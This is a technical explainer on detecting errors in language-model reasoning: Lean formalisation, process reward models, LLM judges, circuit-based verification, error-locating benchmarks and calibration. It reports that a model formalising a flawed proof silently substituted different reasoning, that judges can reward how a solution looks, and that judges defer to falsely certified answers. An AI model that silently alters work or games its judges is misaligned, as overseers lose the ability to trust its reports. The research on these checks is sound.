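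The improvement is large, but many solutions still contain errors. Chen and colleagues checked ten PRoSFI outputs by hand and found invalid deductions in five and minor faults in two others. The judge was almost always right about these ten, though slightly too strict, so its scores are probably informative. The prover checks only the structured list, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this list may omit parts of the ordinary-language reasoning.

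They also tested the method on puzzles about an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. With eight islanders, one more than in any training puzzle, the share of sound solutions rose from 47.9% to 80.9%. But a program could already solve these puzzles by trying all 256 combinations of knights and knaves. Neither dataset shows whether the method would work on a legal or medical question, where nobody has supplied the premises in formal logic.

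### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Research mathematics is a harder test of the same idea. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented a model's attempts at ten research problems and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. For a later set of ten results, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

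On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

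Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. A Lean proof of the same results would have forced the model to find the sign error or a way around it.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and considered seven notable, only one of which had a Lean proof. The release therefore shows that models can write formal proofs for a large amount of new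 mathematics, but that rules can't yet check everything they write.

### Whether the formal proof matches the written one

Even a complete Lean proof may not prove what the author wrote. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a bad proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When *x* is 0, the original expression equals 1 and the factorised one equals −1.

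They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write this argument in Lean. The model used the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. The model kept the statement to be proved but replaced the reasoning, whereas in the silent corrections that Cornish and colleagues found, the translator changed the statement itself. The Lean proof was valid, but anyone who relied on it to check the written proof would have missed the error.

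Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI announced the proof, with a Lean version, in September 2026. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company said that its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. One lemma in the written paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs *m* + 5, so verifying it doesn't establish the paper's lemma. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

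Neither mismatch shows that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

Translating the Lean proof back into English, as HERMES does with individual steps, still leaves someone to judge whether the two English versions make the same argument. Bastounis and colleagues also claim that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. Like the 1936 theorem, this claim concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't show that a typical proof is hard to translate.

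How much people still have to check depends on whether they want to trust the theorem or the written proof. To trust the theorem, a mathematician has to confirm that the final Lean statement and the definitions it uses mean what they should. Trusting the written proof requires someone to compare each step with the formal version, and in the Navier–Stokes case the written proof is more than 120 pages long.

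## Asking a model to judge the steps

A language model can compare a step with the question in ordinary English, without either being translated first. The two main kinds of model used as detectors are trained process reward models and prompted LLM judges. Both can judge any kind of step, including the misread offer in variant (b) and the false remark in variant (d), but their verdicts may be wrong.

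### How a process reward model flags a step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution in turn, usually from 0 to 1, using only the question and the solution up to and including that step. The table shows made-up scores for variant (b).

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. Ten pens cost $30 and the other two cost $6 | 0.9 |
| 2. Taking 10% off $6 leaves $5.40 | 0.4 |
| 3. The order costs $35.40 | 0.3 |

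The detector flags the first step whose score falls below a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5, which would make step 2 the first error here. If every score is above the threshold, the solution passes.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, treat each score as the probability that the step is correct. The probability that step *j* contains the first error is then:

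P(*j*) = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ⱼ₋₁ × (1 − *r*ⱼ)

Here *rᵢ* is the score of step *i*. For step *j* to be the first error, every step before it has to be correct and step *j* has to be wrong. The scores above give a 10% chance that the first error is at step 1, 54% at step 2 and 25% at step 3, which leaves 11% for no error at all. Training raises the probability of the labelled position. The formula doesn't use any steps after the first error, so it suits datasets that record only that step. It doesn't fit the scores of some process reward models, which estimate the chance that the unfinished solution will still reach the right answer.

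The threshold is a fixed rule that the detector applies to an estimate, and researchers choose it in different ways. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses whichever threshold works best on the grade-school part of ProcessBench. It also tries using the drop in score from one step to the next. If the three scores for variant (b) were 0.95, 0.6 and 0.55, none would be below 0.5, but the drop of 0.35 at step 2 would stand out.

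A threshold that suits short solutions may not suit long ones. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, therefore flagged any part of a solution that scored more than one standard deviation below the dataset's average. If the scores followed a bell curve, this rule would flag about 16% of the parts, regardless of how many were wrong.

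### Where the training labels come from

Labeling steps by hand is slow. Pandit and colleagues report over 500 hours of work on the 1,860 steps in their test set, or about 16 minutes a step. Training sets such as the one Lightman and colleagues collected are hundreds of times larger.

Math-Shepherd avoids this cost by having a model finish the solution several times from each step and comparing the final answers with the reference answer. Suppose all eight continuations from "12 × 3 = 36" reach $32.40, but only two of the eight from "taking 10% off $6 leaves $5.40" do, because the model rereads the offer in those two. The first step would get a label of 1 and the second 0.25.

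These labels depend on the model that writes the continuations as well as on the step. A strong model may recover from a mistake, which makes the wrong step look sound, and a weak one may fail on a hard problem even after a correct step. Pandit and colleagues object that the labels measure whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether it is correct. The method also needs a lot of computation and a reference answer for every question.

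*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) replaces the continuations with a measure of how far each step moves the model towards the reference answer. A process reward model trained on these labels did better on all four parts of ProcessBench than one trained on continuations. The same objection applies, because a wrong step can still move a solution towards the right answer.

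Programs can supply exact labels when the steps are simple enough to recalculate. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) labelled arithmetic and true-or-false logic exercises this way. Researchers can also plant errors in correct solutions, so that they know where each one is. For PRMBench, a test set for process reward models, they had a model insert the errors. Pandit and colleagues warn that planted mistakes may not resemble the ones models make on their own.

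Gadetsky and colleagues train a process reward model without labels or reference answers. They show an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a solution with a plus sign after each step before the supposed first error and a minus sign after the step with the supposed error. The probabilities the model assigns to these signs give a plausibility score for that error position. The researchers score many solutions together, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones, and train the process reward model to favour positions that score well. They had to correct the procedure because a batch could score very highly just by having the error at the same position in every solution.

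The resulting model was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at locating first errors on ProcessBench than the original model was when it scored each solution alone. The gain is large, but the original is a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, not one of the best judges. Step labels still seem valuable for this task. Among the models compared in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the most step-level training data and was the strongest overall, while a model trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly.

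### Prompting an LLM judge

An LLM judge needs instructions instead of special training. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test that covers logic and science, the prompt asks only for the number of the first wrong step. Yeadon and colleagues asked for more in their physics study. Their basic prompt contained the question, the numbered solution and the rules for what counts as an error. The judge had to return:

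- whether any step contains a genuine error
- the number of the first wrong step
- a probability, from 0 to 100, that the solution contains at least one error
- one sentence that names the error or explains why the solution is sound

A reader can check a sentence such as "the discount applies to the whole order" against the question, which isn't possible with a bare score of 0.4.

An LLM judge can also read the whole solution before deciding, so a strange final answer may lead it to check the earlier steps more closely. Yeadon and colleagues removed this advantage by showing judges one step at a time, with the later steps hidden. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions that a judge flags and the share of clean ones that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. Eight judges averaged 0.614 with the later steps hidden and 0.637 with the whole solution visible.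 They identified the exact first error in 19.6% of faulty solutions when they saw one step at a time and in 26.1% when they saw everything.

Judging each step separately also gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 3% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 31% of clean 12-step solutions. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the clean physics solutions when it saw them step by step, whereas Claude Fable 5 flagged only about 3%. A weak judge would therefore be a poor choice for interrupting a model while it works.

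Training a model to get high scores from a judge is also risky because, as Gupta and Joshi report, judges and process reward models can reward how a solution looks instead of whether its reasoning is sound.

### Classifying the model's internal computation

Process reward models and LLM judges see only the text. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues instead examine what happens inside a model as it writes each step. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages:

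1. They replace parts of the model with trained substitutes, called transcoders, which express each internal calculation as a small number of active features. Some features correspond to a recognisable operation, such as multiplication.
2. For each step, they trace which features and words influenced the output and record the connections as a graph.
3. They summarise the graph in numbers, such as how many features are active and how densely they connect.
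4. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong.

CRV was tested on Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model. The table gives the chance, as a percentage, that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50.

| Test material | CRV trained on the same material | CRV trained on one other kind (better of two) | Best simpler method |
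|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic exercises | 92.5 | 69.6 | 76.5 |
| True-or-false logic exercises | 75.9 | 61.6 | 58.8 |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 70.2 | 57.0 | 62.6 |

CRV works best on the kind of problem it was trained on and transfers poorly to others. The classifier trained on logic exercises scored 44.4 on word problems, which is worse than guessing. Training one classifier on all three kinds of problem recovered most of the loss, with scores of 90.5 on arithmetic and 70.6 on word problems, but only 65.2 on logic. A developer would therefore need labelled steps from every kind of problem the detector has to cover.

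The simpler methods in the table use the model's output probabilities or more basic readings of its internal state. None is a process reward model or an LLM judge, so the results don't show how CRV compares with either. CRV would also raise a lot of false alarms, because to catch 95% of the wrong steps in word problems, it would have to flag about 80% of the correct ones. An LLM judge supplied the labels for those problems, although people reviewed many of the labels.

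Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues present CRV as a research tool because it needs too much computation for routine use. Its advantage is that it can suggest why a step went wrong. When Llama evaluated 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), it correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the researchers found an unusually active feature associated with multiplying. When they switched that feature off and reran the step, the model added 14 and 7 and reached the correct answer, 147. This single example was chosen to illustrate the idea, so it doesn't show how often such a repair would work.

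### Four benchmarks for locating errors

Researchers compare these detectors on collections of labelled solutions. DeltaBench (He and colleagues) covers long reasoning, *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that use tools such as web search, and Hard2Verify (Pandit and colleagues) covers olympiad solutions.

| Benchmark | Material | What people labelled | Main scores |
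|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 3,400 solutions to maths problems | The first wrong step, if any | Accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions, combined |
| DeltaBench | 1,236 long solutions in maths, programming, science and general reasoning | Every section | Recall and precision, combined |
| Hard2Verify | 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems | Every step | Accuracy on faulty and on correct material, combined |
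| AgentProcessBench | 1,000 agent runs | Every action, as effective, neutral or harmful | Share of steps labelled correctly, and share of runs with the right first error |

ProcessBench's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often the detector locates the exact first error in a faulty solution, and how often it passes a correct one. Unlike the usual F1, it doesn't use precision. A detector that located 30% of first errors and passed 90% of correct solutions would score 45, whereas the ordinary average is 60. One that passed every solution would score 0. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes the score as a balance between sensitivity to errors and the tendency to flag correct reasoning.

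Pandit and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the best ProcessBench score was 78.3, from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. The same model scored 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B, prompted as a judge, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Harder problems probably explain much of the drop, but Hard2Verify also counts unsupported claims as errors, and a model trained on ordinary maths solutions may not have learned to penalise those.

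The next table gives some 2025 Hard2Verify results, using the same kind of F1. Newer models have since replaced most of those listed.

| Detector | Labelling every step | Naming the first error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 2.5 |

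The weak judges failed mainly by passing almost every step. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about a polynomial but proved it at only one point. The annotators marked the step as wrong, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without mentioning the gap.

Pandit and colleagues say that process reward models did worse than random guessing at finding the first error. Their baseline assumes that a guesser is right half the time on both faulty and correct solutions. But a solution has about nine steps, so a random guess would seldom find the first error, and the comparison makes these models look worse than they are.

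The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first "wrong" as the answer, GPT-5 rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5 to 62.8. The same change lowered Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6, so one prompt may not suit every judge. Longer reasoning also helped. When labelling every step, gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 with little reasoning and 74.6 with a lot. A majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B gave no meaningful improvement.

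Pandit and colleagues also suggest that checking may be easier than solving. They had three models judge their own solutions, and the share of steps judged correctly was usually higher than the share written correctly. But a judge that passed every step would be right on exactly the correct steps, so the two shares would be equal. A higher share of correct judgements therefore shows that the judges found some errors, which is a fairly low bar.

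DeltaBench covers much longer reasoning, averaging about 4,400 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-4 divided each solution into sections that each deal with one subtask, and people then labelled the sections. For this benchmark, He and colleagues selected solutions that automatic checks had flagged as possibly wrong, so errors are more common than in ordinary use. The best judge in early 2025, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57.2% of the faulty sections with a precision of 37.4%. Those scores are out of date, but two patterns are worth testing on newer models. First, judges did worse as the solutions got longer, while process reward models scored lower overall but varied less with length. Second, most detectors were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting a bad choice of strategy.

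AgentProcessBench has 8,509 labelled steps. Fan and colleagues added a neutral label because an agent often has to explore. If the agent opens a valid web address and the page fails to load, the step is neutral. If it accepts a customer's claim when it should have checked it, the step is harmful, and so are later steps that depend on the mistake, until the agent corrects it or moves to an unrelated task. Two people labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps. They could see labels suggested by three models, which may have influenced them. But a separate group labelled 100 runs without suggestions and agreed with the final labels on 84.1% of steps.

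The best of the 20 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but got the first error right in only 65.8% of runs. Suppose the first mistake in a ten-step run is at step 4 and affects every later step. A judge that marks errors only from step 5 onward labels nine of the ten steps correctly but still gets the first error wrong. The 65.8% also includes error-free runs where the judge correctly found no error, so it overstates how well the model locates errors. The judges tended to label steps effective when they weren't, and neutral steps were the hardest for them to label.

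It is unclear whether models are worse at judging their own work. A study by He and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower on its own solutions than on those of other models. In Pandit and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. GPT-5 also caught its smallest share in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to see. Yeadon and colleagues found no significant difference when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged its own physics solutions or Claude Fable 5 judged those of an earlier Claude model.

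### What happens when the judge knows the answer

Benchmarks come with reference answers, and evaluations often show them to the judge. Yeadon and colleagues tested how this affects verdicts on the 237 physics solutions, which physicists and models had labelled. In the first condition, eight judges, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, saw each question and solution without the reference answer. In the second, they also saw the correct answer, marked as unverified. In the third, they were told the answer was correct and warned that a solution can reach it through faulty reasoning.

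Balanced accuracy was 0.637 without the answer, 0.712 with the unverified answer and 0.796 with the certified answer. The table compares the first and last conditions.

| Average of eight judges | No answer | Certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Faulty solutions flagged | 61.9% | 83.6% |
| Clean solutions flagged | 34.5% | 24.3% |
| Exact first error named | 26.1% | 37.9% |

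Individual judges differed widely from these averages. Without the answer, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.844 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.795, but none of the other six scored above 0.65. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of all solutions, which gave it the highest recall of the eight but a balanced accuracy of only 0.525.

A judge given the certified answer can detect many faulty solutions without following the argument. A program that flagged every solution whose answer differed from the certified one would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888, higher than the judges' average, even though it couldn't detect errors in solutions that reach the right answer.

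Yeadon and colleagues therefore separated the 24 faulty solutions with right answers from the 83 with wrong answers. On the wrong-answer solutions, certification raised average recall by 29.9 percentage points, and every judge then flagged at least 85% of them. On the right-answer solutions, average recall fell by 8.3 points, from about 52% to 44%. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so the study found no evidence of a gain but can't rule out a small one.

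The researchers found a similar result when they asked the judges to reconsider the same solutions, showing each judge its earlier verdict and revealing the certified answer. Of the solutions they had passed before, the judges now flagged 93.8% of those with wrong answers, but only 18.0% of those that reached the right answer but contained errors.

Certification helped the judges name the exact first error more often, but it also raised the share of faulty solutions with a flag after the true first error from 20.9% to 34.7%. This would be expected if the judges worked backwards from the wrong answer, although the experiment doesn't prove that they did.

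These comparisons involve different solutions, which might differ in other ways. In a further experiment with seven of the judges, Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution the same and changed only the answer that the prompt certified as correct. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they certified the solution's own wrong answer. In the pen problem, this would mean showing the judge variant (b) and telling it that $35.40 is known to be correct.

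When the judges saw a false answer, their flagging rate was 0.659 lower than when they saw the true answer (95% interval 0.602 to 0.711). It was also 0.389 lower than when they saw no answer, so the false answer made them miss errors they would otherwise have caught. In 177 cases, a judge had named the exact first error without seeing any answer. The judges passed 98 of these when they saw the false answer, but only two when they saw the true one.

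Even the strongest judges flagged far fewer of these solutions when the prompt certified the wrong answer as correct. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% when the prompt gave no answer and 19.2% when it certified the wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84.1% to 26.8%.

In the reverse test, which used 50 clean solutions, a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question was certified as correct. This raised the flagging rate by 0.580 (95% interval 0.451 to 0.699). The judges newly flagged a clean solution in 199 cases, and in 165 of those they blamed a step in the middle of the working instead of the conclusion. Some of these flags could be correct if the original labels missed an error, but that is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

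A judge can reasonably trust an answer that the prompt calls correct, since a reliable answer is good evidence about whether the solution went wrong. But the resulting score mixes checking the argument with comparing answers. Yeadon and colleagues recommend also testing judges without the answer and separately reporting how they do on faulty solutions with right answers.

False certificates can also occur by accident, because benchmarks contain wrong reference answers like the ones Yeadon and colleagues had to correct. A judge that relies on one of those answers may pass a solution that makes the same mistake and look for an error in one that avoids it.

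## Turning a judge's score into a probability and a decision

A judge's score of 0.4 means little until someone has checked how often steps with that score are wrong. A user who knows that error rate can decide which steps to flag by weighing how bad it would be to miss an error against how bad it would be to flag a correct step.

### What the number is a probability of

A step's score can estimate the chance that the step is wrong, or the chance that the solution will end in a wrong answer. These probabilities can differ widely, which was also the objection to Math-Shepherd's labels. If a weak model writes "12 × 3 = 36" but often misreads discounts, the step is almost certainly right, but the solution may have a 60% chance of ending in a wrong answer.

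*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines success probability as the chance that a particular model will reach the correct final answer if it continues from the steps so far. A process reward model has no information about which model will continue, so one score can't accurately give the probability of success for both a weak model and a strong one.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) ask their judge separate questions, including whether the final answer is correct and which step contains the first error, with "none" as an option. Flagging steps requires the probability that a step is wrong, but the probability of success is more useful for deciding whether to let a model continue or make further attempts.

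### Calibration error and the Brier score

Let *pᵢ* be the stated probability that step *i* is wrong, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if its label is "wrong" and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is the average squared difference between them over *n* steps:

Brier = (1/*n*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts steps with similar stated probabilities into bins. It measures the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of steps that are wrong, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

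ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*n*) × |average stated probability in bin *b* − share wrong in bin *b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of steps in bin *b*. Lower is better for both measures. The table shows a made-up judge's verdicts on 100 steps, of which 20 are wrong.

| Stated probability | Steps | Wrong steps | Share wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 60 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 30 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
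| 0.90 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The judge overstates the risk by 0.10 in every bin, so its ECE is 0.10. Its Brier score is 0.1175.

A program that gave every step a probability of 0.20 would have an ECE of zero, because all 100 steps would fall in one bin and 20% of them are wrong. But its forecasts would be useless for finding errors, since they would be the same for every step. Its Brier score would be 0.16, worse than the judge's. Park and colleagues warn that ECE can reward this kind of uniform forecast. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore report ECE but compare methods by the Brier score and log-loss, a similar measure that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

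Subtracting 0.10 from each of the judge's probabilities would reduce its ECE to zero and its Brier score to 0.1075. This gain is small compared with the judge's lead over the constant forecast, which comes mostly from sorting the steps well. The Brier score would stay above zero because even perfectly calibrated probabilities leave uncertainty about individual steps.

### Process reward models overestimate success

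Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on solutions by six language models. They estimated the true success probabilities from repeated continuations, as Math-Shepherd does. The scores were usually too high, especially for weaker models and harder problems.

The researchers then fine-tuned the process reward model on continuations from 500 other maths questions. The new version gives low, middle and high estimates of success. The table shows the ECE of the middle estimate for three of the six models. MATH500 resembles the questions used for recalibration, and AIME is harder.

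| Model writing the solutions | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The 0.004 is less impressive than it looks, because Llama-3.2-1B answers only 0.4% of the AIME questions correctly at the first attempt, so forecasting almost zero for every question would also score well. Park and colleagues also report a calibration error that weights every bin equally. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B on AIME, that measure fell only from 0.458 to 0.399, while the ordinary ECE fell from 0.284 to 0.078, so the forecasts in some rarely used bins must still have been far off.

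Part of the original error probably comes from using scores for individual steps to predict whether the whole solution will succeed. A model can take several correct steps on an AIME problem before it fails, so a process reward model that gives those steps high scores may be judging them accurately.

Simpler recalibration methods, such as temperature scaling, apply the same adjustment curve to every score. They work when all the scores are too high in the same way, but they typically failed on AIME.

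Calibration doesn't affect which of several solutions ranks highest, but it matters when the size of the number determines an action. Park and colleagues use success probability to decide how many solutions a model should write. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number needed for a chance *C* of at least one correct solution is:

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − *p*), rounded up

If a model's estimated probability of success is 0.5 per attempt, it needs seven attempts for a 99% chance of at least one correct solution. If the true probability is 0.1, it needs 44, and seven attempts will include a correct solution only 52% of the time.

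With the original scores, this method stopped after about one attempt per question. Llama-3.2-1B then got 22.8% of MATH500 right, compared with 47.6% when it always made 64 attempts and the process reward model chose the best. With recalibrated scores, it got 46.2% right and made 64% as many attempts as when it always made 64.

### Recalibrating a judge with 100 labelled solutions

Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge has 26 billion parameters and gives a probability for each possible answer to a question without writing any text. They ask each question with the options in two different orders and average the results, because the order can affect the verdict. They then adjust the probabilities using a small set of labels. For the question about final answers, the adjustment is:

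log(*r*/(1 − *r*)) = *a* × log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b*

Here *p* is the judge's probability that the answer is correct, *r* is the adjusted probability, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the labels. With *a* at about 1.04 and *b* at about −0.56, a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71 and 0.50 becomes 0.36.

For individual steps, Agnihotri and Kapoor used the 16,548 labelled steps in ProcessBench. With labels from 100 solutions, they reduced the judge's ECE from 0.073 to 0.011. The table compares it with two alternatives.

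| Detector | ECE, 100 labelled solutions | Brier score, 100 labelled solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.012 | 0.051 |
| The general model underlying the judge | 0.015 | 0.058 |

The general model had an ECE of 0.211 before recalibration, so recalibration removed nearly all of the gap in ECE. The three detectors still differ in Brier score because the new judge is better at telling wrong steps from correct ones.

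These results come from the judge's own developers. They fitted the calibration on one half of a benchmark and tested it on the other, so the figure of 0.011 describes performance on data similar to the data used for fitting.

### Models that estimate their own reliability

Process reward models often learn from only a few continuations of each partial solution, which give a noisy estimate of its success probability. If the true probability is 0.5, at least three of four continuations will succeed 31% of the time, but at least 12 of 16 will succeed only 4% of the time. Both results suggest a success probability of 0.75 or more, but the second is much stronger evidence.

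Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a model called BetaPRM on the number of successes instead of the ratio alone. It outputs a success probability, μ, and a concentration, κ, which is higher when the model is surer of μ. Together they define a range of plausible success probabilities with this standard deviation:

σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

With μ at 0.75, a κ of 3 gives a standard deviation of 0.22, and a κ of 99 gives 0.04.

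Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on maths problems with images. When BetaPRM chose the best of 16 solutions, accuracy was on average 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with a standard process reward model, depending on the underlying model. BetaPRM also used a selection rule that penalises uncertain steps, so the gain doesn't come from better scores alone. Using the reliability estimates to decide when to stop generating solutions reduced the amount of text generated by 17% to 34% and slightly raised accuracy.

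BetaPRM was no better at finding wrong steps. Its F1 score rose by about one point with two underlying models, stayed the same with a third and fell by about half a point with the fourth. This makes sense, because someone who must immediately flag or pass a step needs only its probability. The reliability estimate helps when they can gather more evidence first, for example by running more continuations or asking a person.

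### Choosing when to flag

Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps are wrong, and a detector has 90% recall and flags 5% of the correct steps. It flags 18 wrong steps and 49 correct ones, so its precision is 18 out of 67, or 27%. Precision is this low because errors are rare, the same effect that Mohammadi calculated for the customer-support judge.

Whether 27% is good enough depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the detector's 49 false alarms and two misses give a total loss of 49 + (2 × 9) = 67 units, compared with 180 for flagging nothing. If a miss is only twice as bad, the loss is 53 units with the detector and 40 with nothing flagged.

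With a calibrated probability *p* for each step, a user can make this choice step by step. Let a false alarm cost one unit and a miss cost *k* units. Flagging the step costs 1 − *p* on average, and passing it costs *kp*. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

*p* > 1/(*k* + 1)

For *k* = 9, the threshold is 10%. Variant (c), the unmentioned tax, had a 5% chance of being an error, so a checker using this threshold for word problems should pass it. If missing an error on a real invoice were 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be about 2%, and the checker should flag the same step.

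Poor calibration leads to bad decisions under this rule. The made-up judge from the earlier table never assigns a probability below 0.15, so with a threshold of 0.1 it flags all 100 steps. This produces 80 false alarms and a loss of 80 units, the same as acting on the useless constant forecast. After recalibration, the 60 safest steps have a probability of 0.05 and are not flagged. The judge then raises 23 false alarms and misses three errors, for a total loss of 50 units.

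The threshold also has to allow for the length of a solution, because every step adds another chance of a false alarm. If each correct step has an independent 2% chance of being flagged, a correct 30-step solution has a 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%, chance of at least one flag. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.17% per step.

False alarms within a solution are often not independent. A judge confused by unusual notation may wrongly flag many steps in one solution and none in the next, so false alarms would affect fewer solutions than the formula predicts. A developer can check this by counting how many error-free solutions receive a flag.

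### Checking a step without trusting the earlier ones

A wrong step can make later steps look well supported. The research blog DebugML describes a 2025 method for this problem called ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability). It uses a language model to estimate how likely a set of premises is to imply a claim, and works as follows:

1. ARES draws many random sets of the facts given in the question, including each fact with a probability that reflects how far the user trusts it.
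2. For each set, the model estimates the probability that the first step follows from the facts in it. The average over all sets is the step's score.
3. ARES adds the step to each set with the probability estimated for that set.
4. It repeats this for the next step, using whatever each set now contains.

Suppose a solution states that 12 pens cost $38, and the model gives this claim a 10% chance of following from the question. ARES then keeps the claim in about one set in ten. The next step, that the discounted price is $34.20, follows only in those sets, so it also scores about 0.1. A judge that took the $38 as given might score that step close to 1.

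ARES estimates each score from a sample, so it needs enough sets. To be within ε of the exact score with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs:

N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is 185 sets. But the exact score is only what the language model would give if ARES tried every possible set. If the model consistently misreads the shop's offer, the score will be wrong, and more samples will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

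The developers tested ARES with GPT-4o-mini on artificial chains of up to 50 steps, made by removing a rule that the reasoning needed. In one example, ARES gave a score of zero to both the step that used the missing rule and the next step, which depended on it. An ordinary LLM judge accepted the later step. On the more natural solutions in DeltaBench, an LLM judge did as well as ARES. DebugML says this is because inherited errors aren't consistently labelled as errors in DeltaBench.

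### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to choose a threshold for a score, which limits how often the result will be wrong. The score needn't be calibrated. The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new case is no different in kind from the labelled ones, so any ordering of them all would be equally likely.

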